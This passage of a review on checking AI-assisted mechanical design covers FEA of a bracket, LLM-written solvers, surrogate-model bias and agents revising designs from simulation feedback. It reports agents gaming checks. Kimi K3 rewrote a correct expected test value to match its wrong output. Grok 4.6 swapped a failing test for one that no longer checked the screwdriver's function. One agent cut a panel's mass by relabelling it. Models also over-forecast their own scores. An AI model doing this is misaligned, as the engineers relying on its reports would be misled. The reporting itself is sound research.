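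Wilke attributes the stress peaks to a singularity at the edge of a screw hole, where the model abruptly stops the metal from moving. The mesh results fit this explanation, with the peak rising from 1166 MPa on a coarser mesh to 1651 MPa on the finer one while the deflection at the tip differed by only 2.7%. Two meshes can't prove it, though, because a slowly converging peak would also rise. A third mesh would have shown whether the changes were shrinking.

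The agents then doubled the bracket's thickness to 5 mm. The FEA stress at the inside of the bend was 156.6 MPa, still above the 133 MPa limit, but the assessing agent called this a conditional pass. If the limit were applied strictly, the redesign would fail on the FEA stress but pass on the hand formula, because doubling the thickness cuts the formula's stress from 480 to 120 MPa. An engineer therefore has to decide, before seeing the results, which stress the limit applies to.

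Some of the inputs were also wrong, and refining the mesh would not have revealed this. When Wilke measured the real bracket, its arms were 150 mm long and 3 mm thick, not 125 mm and 2.5 mm. Correcting both dimensions reduces the hand-calculated stress from 480 to 400 MPa. The two errors happen to cancel exactly in the formula for deflection, which depends on the cube of the ratio of length to thickness.

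Wilke reports no load test, so we can't tell from the study which support assumption was closest to reality. He notes that the checks between the agents relied on language models, and that a professional engineer must sign off on any such analysis.

### Can language models write the simulation code?

Wilke's agents prepared input files for a solver that many engineers already use. Language models can also write the solver itself, which adds the risk of faulty code. A solver with a wrong equation may still run and produce a convincing picture of the stresses.

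*FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026) lists several standard ways to catch this, including patch tests and equilibrium checks. In a patch test, the programmer stretches a small block of irregular elements in a way that should produce the same stress everywhere, and checks that it does. In an equilibrium check, the programmer checks that the forces at the supports balance the applied loads. For the bracket, the support forces should add up to 500 N.

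*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) tested 15 models on 17 harder tasks, such as simulating metal that yields, plates that bend and structures that vibrate. Each model had five attempts per task and couldn't run its code. The researchers compared each program's output with a correct program's output. Separately, they asked the models to write tests, and counted a test as successful only if it accepted the correct program and rejected known faulty ones.

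Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the best code, with 87.1% of its programs correct, but only 49.9% of its tests were successful. GPT-6 Astra did about equally well on both, at 82.4% for code and 82.6% for tests. So a model that is good at writing a solver may be much worse at telling whether one is correct.

Six models were also allowed to run and revise their code before submitting it. Claude Opus 5, with a simple set of tools, had an estimated 96.5% chance of getting at least one of three attempts right, but only a 77.1% chance of getting all three right. The higher figure is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is correct.

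What went wrong when an agent checked its own work and still submitted a faulty program? Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 such cases, many of which had more than one problem:

- In 73.1%, the tests didn't cover enough situations. GPT-5.6 Sol tested a 3D solver only on a perfect cube, and the solver failed on a distorted mesh.
- In 70.3%, the agent relied on general properties, such as the symmetry of the stiffness matrix, which many wrong programs also have.
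- In 28.5%, the program and its tests shared the same error. Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the misreading in both.
- In 12.0%, the agent explained away a failed test or changed it to fit the program. In one case, Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its own wrong output.

These percentages are approximate because AI judges sorted the cases. All three agreed on every label in only 104 cases, and a fourth model decided the rest.

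One remedy is to have someone else write the tests. In a further experiment, one model wrote the code and another tested it, using the task description but not the source code. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a solver for rubber-like materials that matched a known solution to about eleven decimal places. GPT-6 Astra then tested it with other loads and meshes and found failures. For example, when Astra moved the whole boundary sideways by the same amount, a point in the middle didn't move with it. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative and fixed it.

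With the roles reversed, 79 of 85 submissions were correct, and the estimated chance of three correct attempts in a row was 88.8%. The best result for a single agent was 78.8%. This is encouraging, but some of the gain may come from using stronger models, because the researchers never let Astra or Fable run and revise code alone.

For most parts, using an established solver is still safer than having a model write a new one, but the inputs need to be checked.

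### Checking the solver, the model and the result

Luo, Lin and colleagues built a system that checks for errors at three layers (*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework*, 2026). It designs beams, trusses and frames for buildings, but the same approach could apply to a machine part.

The first layer checks the solver on ten standard problems. Its result must be within 1% of the exact answer where a formula gives one, and within 2% or 3% of a separate model in the commercial program ANSYS for the other problems.

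The second layer checks that the language model has set up the right problem. Software confirms that the structure has nodes, loads and at least one support restraint, and the user looks at a drawing before the analysis starts. The software check is weak because a flat structure needs at least three restraints to stop it from sliding or rotating, and a beam can have three in the wrong places. The drawing should help, but the experiments used scripted replies instead of real users, so they didn't measure how many mistakes people would notice.

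The third layer compares the results with building-code limits on stress and deflection. If a beam bends 21% more than the limit allows, the system gives the language model that figure and prompts it to use a deeper section or a stronger material. The model can try up to ten times.

Across 44 cases, this feedback raised the share of designs that met the limits from 56.8% to 98.6%. Adding more agents without the feedback made no difference. The six failures in the 440 runs were all frames with an unsuitable basic layout, which the system couldn't change. It reported them as failures and left the decision to the engineer.

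Each design's lowest safety factor fell on average from about 10.4 to 6.7, while the designs used 5.8% less material. Many of the original designs were far stronger than they needed to be, so this isn't necessarily bad. But extra strength also protects against errors in the model and loads that nobody considered. The accuracy of the assumed loads and limits therefore matters more when software trims a design towards those limits.

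The 98.6% compliance score also comes from the same checker that guided the repairs, so a design can break a rule the checker lacks and still count as compliant. Luo and colleagues leave a blind comparison by registered engineers to future work.

### What physical tests add

Everything so far compares one calculation with another. Validation against physical tests is the main way to find wrong physics or inputs.

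Suppose the FEA predicts that the loaded end of the plain bracket will move 0.48 ± 0.02 mm, but a laboratory applies the 500 N and measures 0.60 ± 0.03 mm. The two ranges don't overlap, so something is wrong. The most likely cause is that the bolts and the wall move slightly under load, while they are fixed in the model.

The engineer could calibrate the model by adjusting its supports until it predicts 0.60 mm. But because the model was adjusted to match that test, the match is no longer evidence that the model can predict deflection. The engineer would need a new test, perhaps with a different load position, to check that.

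The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes one of the two standards that set out how to do this work, the *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Solid Mechanics* (2019), known as V&V 10 and reaffirmed in 2025. It provides a common vocabulary and general guidance. ASME (2026) now calls it VVUQ 10, where UQ stands for uncertainty quantification, and says it covers checks on the code and the calculation, the design of validation experiments, and uncertainty.

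NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), NASA-STD-7009B, requires analysts to record the domain of validation, the range of inputs over which the model's results agree well enough with the reference data. If they use the model outside that range, they must attach a warning that states which limit they exceeded, by how much and with what consequences. For example, if engineers validated a bracket model for loads up to 500 N at room temperature, an analysis at 800 N or 150 °C would need this warning.

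The range can differ for each quantity the model predicts. How far the end of the bracket moves is poor evidence about the peak stress in a notch, because a small notch barely affects this movement. To check the stress, the laboratory could glue a strain gauge, a thin sensor that measures stretching, next to the notch.

NASA grades validation evidence from 0 to 4:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | Insufficient evidence |
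| 1 | The problem is clear and the model's assumptions suit it |
| 2 | Results agree with measurements on a representative system, for at least some important quantities |
| 3 | Results agree with measurements on the real system in a representative environment, for all important quantities |
| 4 | Results agree with measurements on the real system in its operating environment, across its full range of use and for every quantity |

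From level 2 upwards, a more detailed simulation that meets the same level can replace the measurements. This is common for surrogate models, which are fast learned approximations of slow simulations. NASA doesn't set a minimum level, but the project has to determine and report the level it reached.

Generated designs make validation harder because a test on one shape may be weak evidence about the next. A model that predicts the bending of a solid plate well could be inaccurate for a lattice of thin struts, where small defects and buckling matter more. A team that generates a hundred brackets can't test them all, so it has to explain why the few it tests represent the rest. Aviation authorities expect tests to support structural analysis, and ASME's V&V 40 standard for medical devices calls for more evidence when a decision relies heavily on the model or a mistake would do more harm.

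### Loads nobody specified

A simulation can have correct code, a fine mesh, accurate inputs and good agreement with tests, and still only answer the question someone asked.

In Wilke's study, the 5 mm redesign got its conditional pass with 200 N spread along the shelf arm, but failed with the same load at the tip. Moving the load to the tip doubles the bending stress calculated with the hand formula from 120 to 240 MPa, above the 200 MPa at which the steel was assumed to yield. The agents caught this because they had included a tip load. They didn't analyse whether the screws would pull out of a plasterboard wall, which is a common way for shelves to fall.

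Conventional design gives some protection against loads the engineer did not analyse. If the 500 N force pushes the plain aluminium bracket sideways, along its 60 mm width, the bending stress is only about 8 MPa, compared with 62.5 MPa in the direction analysed. This extra strength is incidental, because the plate had to be wide enough for two rows of bolts. A topology-optimised bracket may have little of it unless the engineer listed a sideways load.

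Engineers have to fill in the list with information from people who install and use the part, measurements on similar parts in service, and records of how earlier parts broke, because more computing can't supply that information.

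## Can a fast learned model stand in for the simulation?

An FEA run shows whether one bracket is strong enough, but an optimiser searching for the best bracket may have to evaluate thousands, and each run can take hours. Engineers therefore often use a surrogate model. They simulate a sample of designs, train a model to predict the results from the shape, and test it on designs they held back from training. The optimiser then searches using only the model's predictions.

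A fast learned model can save years of computing time. Yeh (2026), in *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design*, studied a power module, a package of electronics that switches the current in electric cars. One simulation took 2.9 hours on average, while one prediction from the learned model took milliseconds. Each search used 20,000 predictions, and running that many simulations one after another would take more than six years.

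The gap can be just as large for computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which calculates how air flows around a shape. Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues (2026), in *ShapeBench*, a collection of 103 aerodynamic design tasks, give these times for one evaluation:

| Design | Surrogate | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Airfoil (the cross-section of a wing) | 1.2 milliseconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Swept wing | 0.14 seconds | 50 minutes on a graphics processor |
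| Passenger car | 72 seconds | 90 processor-hours |
| Delta wing | 0.1 seconds on a graphics processor | 450 processor-hours |

### Why a low average error is not enough

Suppose a surrogate predicts the peak stress in five versions of the notched bracket, and the limit is again 184 MPa.

| Version | True stress (MPa) | Surrogate's error | Predicted stress (MPa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 176 | +10 | 186 |
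| B | 181 | +4 | 185 |
| C | 187 | −1 | 186 |
| D | 192 | −17 | 175 |
| E | 198 | +4 | 202 |

The errors average zero, and their average size is 7.2 MPa, or about 4%. But an optimiser that looks for the lowest predicted stress will choose D, which has the largest error and breaks the limit. It will also reject A and B, the only two versions that pass.

Choosing the design with the best surrogate score tends to favour designs whose scores are better than their true values. *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that search for better wings, writes the surrogate's score for design i as sᵢ = yᵢ + εᵢ, where yᵢ is the true value and εᵢ is an error that averages zero over randomly chosen designs. The optimiser chooses the design with the lowest sᵢ, which may be low because the design is good or because it has a large negative error. *WingBench* credits this idea, the optimizer's curse, to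 a 2006 work by Smith and Winkler.

*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the bias from Jensen's inequality. If each design's error averages zero, then:

E[min sᵢ] ≤ min E[sᵢ] = min yᵢ

Here E means the average over many possible surrogates. On average, the lowest predicted stress is no higher than the stress in the best design, and the chosen design may not be the best one.

The bias grows with the number of candidates. If 100 brackets all have a true peak stress of 195 MPa, and the surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 MPa, the lowest prediction will average about 170 MPa. The selected bracket will appear to pass comfortably even though every bracket fails. With 10,000 brackets, the lowest prediction will average about 156 MPa.

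Real searches are usually less extreme, because similar designs tend to have similar errors and some designs really are better than others. If the true stresses and the errors are normally distributed, with standard deviations τ and σ respectively, then on average a fraction σ²/(σ² + τ²) of the chosen design's predicted advantage over the average design is error. With σ = 10 MPa and τ = 30 MPa, that fraction is 10%. Late in a search, when only good designs remain, τ might fall to 10 MPa, which would raise the fraction to half.

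### Outside the training data

A surrogate can also be wrong because the search has moved to designs unlike any it was trained on. For the plain bracket, the hand formula gives a bending stress of 4,000/t² MPa, where t is the thickness in millimetres. Suppose an engineer calculates the stress at 6, 8 and 10 mm and fits a parabola through the results. This surrogate is accurate to within 3% between 6 and 10 mm.

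The engineer then asks for the lightest plate with a stress below 184 MPa. The search returns a thickness of about 4.05 mm, where the parabola predicts just under 184 MPa but the formula gives 244 MPa. Testing the surrogate on more plates between 6 and 10 mm would not have revealed this error.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a more extreme case, in which a model is accurate and well calibrated on past data but the option it ranks highest has no real benefit. *HFORD* (2026) describes the same problem in designing components for millimetre-wave chips. A surrogate that did well on held-out designs can predict that a design will match the target almost perfectly, even though the full electromagnetic simulation shows that it misses by a wide margin.

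### What full simulations found

Yeh trained surrogates on 48 simulated power modules and tested them on 12 others. The test R² was 0.99 for warpage (how far the module bends out of shape) but only about 0.31 for stress in the ceramic layer. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average.

The optimisers then looked for designs with low warpage, stress and solder strain. The lowest stress the surrogate predicted was about 9.6 MPa, compared with 10.55 MPa for the best of the original 60 designs. FEA gave about 12.9 MPa for the same designs, so the prediction was 26% too low and the stress was actually higher than in the best original design. The warpage predictions for the selected designs were all within 1.1%.

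The low test score suggested that the stress surrogate was unreliable, although cross-validation on the training designs had given a higher score of 0.81. The searches also moved into regions with little training data. Of the designs kept by one optimiser, 82% had at least one layer thickness within 1% of the edge of the allowed range. The exact size of the stress error is uncertain because refining the mesh changed the FEA stress by up to 16%.

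In ShapeBench's car task, every optimiser reached a very low predicted drag, but the cars had visibly drooping rear ends, which is good evidence that the optimisers found unrealistic designs. The surrogate's training data came from 12,000 simulations run under a restricted software licence, and the benchmark has no way to simulate new cars, so nobody knows how wrong the drag predictions are.

For the airfoil with the best ratio of lift to drag, the surrogate's predicted ratio differed from the simulated one by about 9%. For some intermediate designs, the difference was as much as 18%. Dividing one prediction by another can magnify their errors. If predicted lift is 3% too high and predicted drag is 6% too low, the ratio is almost 10% too high.

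In *EngiBench*, Felten, Apaza and colleagues (2025) report a more complete failure with a power converter circuit. They trained surrogates to predict the circuit's voltage gain and its ripple, the unwanted fluctuation in the output. An optimiser then used them to search for the best trade-offs, meaning designs where improving one property would worsen the other. In all ten runs, the predicted trade-offs differed sharply from a circuit simulator's results for the same designs.

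The researchers had tuned the surrogates carefully and averaged several neural networks. Averaging reduces the effect of random differences between networks, but it can't remove an error they all share. Felten and colleagues mainly blame the ripple, which takes extreme values in some designs. The simulator takes only 0.66 seconds per circuit, so it could evaluate 20,000 designs in under four hours. An engineer might not need a surrogate here.

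### A surrogate that held up

The best counter-evidence comes from *NeuralFoil* (Sharpe and Hansman, 2025), which presents a learned model that predicts the results of XFoil, an established program for analysing airfoils. Sharpe and Hansman generated almost eight million XFoil cases and held back 5% for testing. The largest version of the model had an average drag error of 2.0% on the test cases, many of them difficult, and 0.37% on a set of 189 easier cases. It can analyse 100,000 cases in 12 seconds, while XFoil takes 42 minutes.

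Sharpe and Hansman call design optimisation "an adversarial process" because an optimiser exploits the model's errors as well as the physics. To test for this, they redesigned the airfoil of Daedalus, a human-powered aircraft built at MIT. They searched for the shape with the lowest average drag at six values of lift, with limits on the wing's twisting moment, its trailing-edge angle and its thickness at two points. The search took about seven seconds.

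When analysed in XFoil, an airfoil optimised with NeuralFoil performed much like one optimised with XFoil and like the one an expert had designed for the aircraft, though its slightly hollow underside would have caused trouble for the wing's covering. The NeuralFoil paper concludes that the model is reasonably resistant to exploitation on practical problems.

This test covers only one problem, and because NeuralFoil learned to imitate XFoil, it can't reveal errors that the two share. The 9% gap in the ShapeBench airfoil task also came from NeuralFoil, in a search that optimised the airfoil for a single flight condition. In a task that covered several conditions, the error was at most 2.67% for the best designs from all the optimisers. One likely reason is that an error at one condition improves a design's score less when the airfoil also has to do well at others.

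### Keeping the search where the surrogate is reliable

NeuralFoil gives a confidence score with each prediction, and an engineer can require the search to keep it above a minimum. The score is:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z − d²)))

The network learns z from whether XFoil reached a solution in similar cases. The distance d measures how far the design and flight conditions are from the average of the training data, allowing for how much each input normally varies. The confidence is 0.88 when z − d² is 2 and 0.12 when it is −2. Far from the training data, d² becomes much larger than z, so the confidence falls towards zero.

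Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*, used this score while designing a small glider's wing together with its control movements. They required a confidence of at least 0.6, but only near the speeds and angles that the glider would actually meet. For a short landing, they also tried the search without this constraint:

| | With constraint | Without constraint |
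|---|---|---|
| Predicted landing cost (lower is better) | 192 | 160 |
| Confidence | 0.97 | Almost 0 |
| Median error compared with XFoil | 3.5% | 13%, where XFoil gave an answer |

The unconstrained design looked 17% better, but its upper surface crossed its lower one, so nobody could build it. XFoil failed to reach a solution at 92% of the conditions near its flight path, so the 13% error covers only the remaining 8%.

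The constraint takes almost no extra computing. Its main drawback is that it can exclude good designs just because they are unusual, which matters if the search is meant to find something new. A prediction with a high score can also still be wrong, because the score only indicates that XFoil would probably reach a solution, and XFoil can be wrong too.

### Retraining where the search goes

Another remedy is to simulate the designs the search selects, add the results to the training data and search again. Yeh did this with the first 13 selected power modules. The stress error fell from 13–17% to 1–3% for the designs with the best balance of properties. For the designs with the lowest stress, it fell from 26% to about 10%, and a third round barely improved it. None of the simulated designs had less stress than the best of the original 60.

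This requires more simulation. Yeh's 23 extra runs took about 3 hours each, roughly 70 hours in total, compared with 174 hours for the original data. *Learning While Searching* (2026) describes a method that updates the surrogate after every simulated proposal. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025), the surrogate instead produces hundreds of thousands of designs between rounds of checking and retraining.

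It also helps to choose the original training shapes well. Wei, Dufour and colleagues (2026), in *Aerodynamic Shape Design Space Exploration with Deep Latent Diffusion Model*, trained the same kind of surrogate on four sets of airfoils and used each one to maximise the ratio of lift to drag:

| Training shapes | R² along the search | Predicted ratio | Simulated ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 existing airfoils | 0.20 | 4.87 | 5.84 |
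| 500 wide variations on one airfoil | 0.33 | 6.43 | 6.62 |
| 500 narrow variations on it | 0.80 | 6.73 | 6.94 |
| 500 AI-generated airfoils, guided by the task's thickness limit | 0.96 | 8.26 | 7.72 |

The last set gave the most accurate surrogate and the best airfoil, but its final prediction was 7% too high, while the other three were too low. The final prediction therefore tends to be optimistic but isn't always, because a surrogate can be too pessimistic across the whole region that a search explores.

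### Confirming the result

The engineer can check the surrogate's prediction by running the full simulation on the final design. *Deep Learning-Accelerated Surrogate Optimization for High-Dimensional Well Control in Stress-Sensitive Reservoirs* (2026), a study of oil and gas wells, makes this a standard step. If the two results differ by more than a set tolerance, the engineer can run more simulations and retrain the surrogate.

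Confirmation can take a lot of computing. *CANTO* (2026) describes checks on simplified car shapes that each divided the air into about 22 million cells and calculated the flow over 133,333 time steps. It is sensible to confirm several designs rather than only the top one, and then choose from those that pass. This still takes far less computing than simulating every candidate. Similarly, once one design has passed the full check, the baseline methods in *WingBench* recommend the best design that has passed, never an untested one.

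Confirmation catches designs like version D of the bracket, but it can't recover versions A and B if the search has discarded them. It also checks only what the simulation calculates. In *Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization* (2026), researchers optimised 20 cars with each of several methods, aiming for a 30% cut in the drag predicted by the surrogate. For two of the methods, CFD confirmed cuts of about 19% and 21%, but the optimiser had achieved them by wrecking the shape of the car.

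A drag simulation can't detect that problem, so someone has to add the missing requirement. For the drooping cars in ShapeBench, an automated review that combined fixed checks with a language model's assessment suggested a minimum ground clearance at the rear.

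## Can AI agents test and correct their own designs?

When a design fails a check, an engineer changes it and runs the check again. An agent can do the same if it gets the results back. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) judged language models' designs in nine fields of engineering by simulating the designs instead of comparing answers. Benchmarks from 2026 also return simulation results to the agent so it can revise the design.

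### The loop, applied to an off-road frame

Son and colleagues tested this with Hephaestus-CCX, a set of 50 engineering briefs based on sources such as patents, supplier datasheets, standards and student competitions. Each brief lists requirements with numerical limits. The agent writes a CadQuery program and names the faces where the loads and supports act. A controller, which is ordinary software without a language model, combines the resulting solid with the brief's fixed analysis template and runs CalculiX. It then sends the agent a short report of what failed, and the agent revises the design.

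The agent has the limits from the start, as an engineer would. But it can't see the analysis files, and the controller produces the verdict.

One brief asks for the frame of a single-seat off-road vehicle, made from steel tube with an outer diameter of 25.4 mm and walls 3.05 mm thick. The frame has to survive impacts, a rollover and a hard bump at the wheel. Its requirements include these:

| Requirement | Limit | Where it applies |
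|---|---|---|
| Outer diameter of the main tubes | 25.4 mm | The shape itself |
| Highest von Mises stress in the tubes | At most 246.7 MPa | All four load cases |
| Movement at the driver's helmet | At most 25 mm | Two load cases |
| Buckling load factor | At least 1.5 | Rollover |

The stress limit is the steel's yield strength, 370 MPa, divided by a safety factor of 1.5. Buckling needs its own check because a slender tube in compression can bow sideways long before the metal yields. The load factor is the load at which the simulation predicts buckling, divided by the applied load.

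A hand calculation shows why the stress limit isn't enough. For a straight tube of length L that can pivot at both ends, the buckling load is π²EI/L², where E is the stiffness of steel (about 205,000 MPa) and I is the cross-section's resistance to bending (about 13,600 mm⁴). A tube one metre long buckles at about 28 kN, when the stress in it is only about 129 MPa, so it would pass the stress check and still collapse. A brace at the midpoint halves L and quadruples the buckling load. A useful failure report should lead to this kind of change.

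### What the feedback repaired

Son and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, at two reasoning settings each. All 400 first attempts failed at least one requirement. After one round of feedback, 1 of the 400 revised designs met every requirement. The share of requirements met rose by an average of 13.4 percentage points, although Claude Opus 4.7 at one setting did slightly worse on single-part briefs after feedback.

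The researchers then gave GPT-5.5 up to ten attempts at each brief, which took an average of 68 minutes per brief. Nine of the 50 designs met every requirement. On average, designs met 60.5% of their requirements, compared with 38.8% for the same model after a single round of feedback. The extra attempts weren't the only cause, because the longer run also included a written design plan, the 21 rendered views and, after the sixth attempt, more detailed FEA reports. Results improved most when the agent first received the image review and when the reports began to include the size of each failure and the load case that caused it.

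The agent's fixes varied widely across the nine passes. It made a real structural repair to a steel column that was too slender, rebuilding it as four braced posts. A launcher passed after the agent replaced fragile detail with a simpler body. In three other cases, the structure was already adequate and the agent mainly added missing data, such as a mass value under the name the checker required.

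An agent reduced a spacecraft panel's mass from about 70 to 4.2 kg per square metre without changing its outline, by describing it as a lightweight sandwich panel instead. Someone would still have to confirm that a real panel with those properties exists.

The controller's verdict clearly depends on a part's documentation as well as the part itself, so the nine passes may include structures that weren't repaired, and some of the 400 failures may have been sound parts with incomplete data. Each configuration was run only once, and newer models may do better.

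### Testing whether a mechanism works

Unlike a frame, which only has to stay in one piece, a mechanism has to move, and different designs for the same job need different tests. For example, a test of an alarm clock has to start with raising the weight if a falling weight drives the clock, or with winding the spring if a spring does.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Actually Work?*, dealt with this by splitting the work between two agents. Their benchmark, FunCADBench, has 46 kinds of mechanism, from a hinged toolbox to a coin sorter. Each has a fixed test template that lists the operations to perform and the results required. One agent designs the mechanism. A second agent, which can't change the geometry, works out how to apply the template to that design, for example by identifying the handle and choosing where to measure the movement. A program then simulates the motion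 and checks whether the mechanism passed. The researchers call this arrangement FunCAD-Harness.

Four models each had one attempt per mechanism, with up to three hours of working time. At least one of them solved 34 of the 46 tasks.

| Complexity | Tasks | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Medium | 20 | 18 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
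| High | 15 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All four models did worst where the mechanism depended on parts catching, sliding or locking against each other.

To find out how much the structured tests helped, Zhang and colleagues repeated the work with less support:

| What the designing agent had | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements only | 1 of 46 | 3 of 46 |
| The requirements and a simulator | 8 | 10 |
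| The full harness, but with pass/fail results only | 0 | 8 |
| The full harness, with detailed results | 22 | 19 |

The increase from 8 to 22 is the most useful comparison for GPT-6 Astra, because the agent could run simulations in both cases. When it chose its own tests, it sometimes didn't test everything the design had to do. For an alarm clock, it simulated ten minutes of timekeeping and tested the striker separately, but never tested the whole sequence of setting the alarm, letting it go off and stopping it while the clock kept time. In the finished clock, a wheel overlapped the alarm lever.

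An agent can also drop a necessary test during revision. Grok 4.6 tested a ratchet screwdriver under load for 1.4 seconds, but the test gave invalid numbers. The model replaced it with a 0.2-second run that worked but no longer checked whether the screwdriver drove a screw.

GPT-6 Astra's score of zero with pass/fail results is misleading because the agent stopped early in 43 of the 46 runs and handed over partial work, typically with more than two hours left. Its output often cited too little information to choose the next change. Grok 4.6 worked until time ran out in 36 runs and solved eight tasks.

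A gripper designed by Claude Fable 5.1 shows how detailed test results can help an agent correct its design. The gripper had to grasp a block, hold it under load, release it and repeat the cycle. It passed a short test of one grasp. In the full test, the block tipped over after its release, so the jaws closed on nothing and the second grip force was 0 N instead of at least 10 N. Fable widened the pads and the block's support and reduced the operating force. The second grip then reached 14.4 N, and the design passed all 16 checks.

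The Zhejiang study of GPT-6 Astra found that revisions can also introduce faults. When Grok 4.6 enlarged a flywheel to keep an engine linkage turning, the wheel hit a cylinder. The agent caught the collision by rechecking the clearances, which is a good reason to rerun every test after every change.

Records of earlier failures also help. Grok 4.6 solved 36 tasks when it had up to eight attempts per task and access to the records of earlier attempts, compared with 24 when it had eight attempts without those records.

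### What the mechanism tests leave uncertain

A pass in FunCADBench means that the mechanism worked in a simplified simulation. The simulator treats most parts as perfectly rigid, and it can replace gear teeth, springs and catches with formulas for the forces they should produce. Simulating full tooth contact is much slower. Six seconds of a three-stage gearbox took about 90 minutes, and the limit for a formal test was five minutes. But a formula that passes rotation from one gear to the next can't show whether the actual teeth would jam or skip.

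A separate check tests the original CAD geometry for overlaps ten times per simulated second. A crank turning once a second moves 36° between these checks, so a brief overlap could be missed unless the motion simulation also detects the contact. The checks also leave out manufacturing variation, which can determine whether a part slides or sticks. The researchers printed and assembled a few of the mechanisms, including a counter and a timer, but only as examples.

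The tests are another source of error. GPT-6 Astra configured the final tests for every model's designs, including its own. If it applies a load to the wrong part, a bad mechanism can pass or a good one can fail.

The designing agent may also change some operating conditions. One windscreen wiper failed its motion checks, then passed with the same geometry after the agent asked for gentler speed control and a longer observation period. The required sweep and speed did not change, so this may have been a reasonable correction to the test. But a reviewer has to know about it, because the wiper has passed only with the gentler speed control.

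### Cases the agent could not see

In both benchmarks, the agent revised its design using feedback on the same requirements that later decided its score, so the score doesn't show how the design would perform in conditions the agent never tested. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly by giving agents some cases to work with and keeping others hidden for the final scoring. When an agent finished, a separate offline program scored its frozen submission on both sets, using the same formula.

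The benchmark has 26 tasks, and five of them are in physical engineering:

- Concrete buildings: improve a procedure that sizes the frame of a building, so that it produces cheaper designs that still meet the building code.
- Aircraft: design a small electric aircraft for three missions.
- Drawing to CAD: write software that turns drawings without dimensions into CadQuery programs.
- Scan to CAD: do the same from noisy 3D scans.
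- Parametric CAD: rebuild free-form parts from calibrated drawings, then produce variants that fit different spaces.

Fourteen models made eight attempts at each task, with time limits of 4 to 16 hours for these five. For a raw result r, the score is:

score = 100 × (r − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

Scores below 0 count as 0, and scores above 100 count as 100. The baseline is usually the result of the starting solution. The ceiling is an estimate of what is achievable, except in the CAD tasks, where it is a practically exact copy of the part.

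| Task | Average on provided cases | Average on hidden cases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete buildings | 27.9 | 24.8 | 3.1 |
| Aircraft | 42.3 | 29.1 | 13.2 |
| Drawing to CAD | 40.8 | 21.5 | 19.3 |
| Scan to CAD | 36.3 | 26.0 | 10.3 |
| Parametric CAD | 48.8 | 29.6 | 19.2 |
| All five | 39.2 | 26.2 | 13.0 |

These averages include some weak models. The best models scored much higher on the hidden cases, with 59.6 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 57.3 for GPT-6 Astra across the five tasks. Cole and colleagues also rejected tasks that leading models already did well on, so the scores are probably lower than they would be on typical engineering work.

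The most extreme example comes from Gemini 4 Argon's best attempt at the drawing task. Its software scored a perfect 1.00 on two example parts, a flange and a bracket, so anyone who had looked only at those would have thought it was finished. On a hidden flange it scored 0.14, because the outline was too large and the top edge was cut back. On a hidden bracket it scored 0.00, because it produced a short, straight block where the part had a leaning upright.

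In the aircraft task, the agent could not access the simulator that scored the design. It could measure parts with a limited set of bench tests, write its own physics models and make twelve practice flights. The simulator then flew the aircraft 34 times with different winds, build errors and mechanical conditions. Only one of the 112 attempts, by Claude Fable 5.2, reached the ceiling.

Worse results on the hidden cases don't prove that an agent tailored its work to the examples, because the hidden cases may be harder. The aircraft's hidden flights were deliberately different from its practice flights, and building size explained part of the gap in the concrete task. An engineer mainly needs to know whether the agent can predict the drop.

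The agents predicted their own scores poorly. Cole and colleagues gave each model the log of its own finished run and asked it to forecast the hidden score. Across all the benchmark's domains, including software and machine learning, all fourteen models were too optimistic, and the forecasts were 21 points too high on average. The models also gave ranges that should have contained the true score 80% of the time but contained it only 55% of the time.

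### Why more checking did not close the gap

Most of the agents checked their work a lot, so too little checking doesn't seem to explain the gap. Cole and colleagues examined 96 final submissions from six models in the drawing and scan tasks. In 92% of them, the software compared the solid it had built with the drawing or scan and used the result to improve the solid. Across the three CAD tasks, software with this check had about the same gap as software without it.

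The researchers then disabled the check in 16 submissions from GPT-6.1 Sol. Scores fell by about 26 points on the hidden cases and 47 points on the provided ones. The check was therefore useful, but it widened the gap because it helped most on the parts the agent had used to develop it.

The researchers also tried telling agents to check more. They took 192 finished submissions for the concrete task and a software task, and had agents work on each for another hour under each of two instructions. The first was to improve the submission. The second was to compare every change with the current version on the provided cases and keep the original if nothing was better. With the second instruction, agents kept the original about seven times as often, but the average hidden score was practically the same.

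The likely reason is that the extra checks used the same kind of cases. In 80 of the 92 runs that made a submission worse, the score on the provided cases stayed level or rose. Repeating a test that uses only upright brackets, for example, won't reveal that a drawing reader can't handle a leaning one.

New test cases from someone else are more likely to reveal such a fault. In the solver experiment by Hamdi and colleagues, a second model found errors by trying loads and meshes that the first had not tried. For a bracket, a different engineer or agent could write the load cases and hold some back until the design is final.

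### What an agent's own tests are still good for

A test can be too generous to every design and still put them in roughly the right order. Cole and colleagues checked this by choosing, from each model's eight attempts at a task, the one with the best score on the provided cases:

| Task | Hidden score, average attempt | Hidden score, chosen attempt | Hidden score, best attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
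| Concrete buildings | 24.8 | 36.5 | 40.5 |
| Aircraft | 29.1 | 50.1 | 54.4 |
| Drawing to CAD | 21.5 | 24.9 | 26.6 |
| Scan to CAD | 26.0 | 28.1 | 31.9 |
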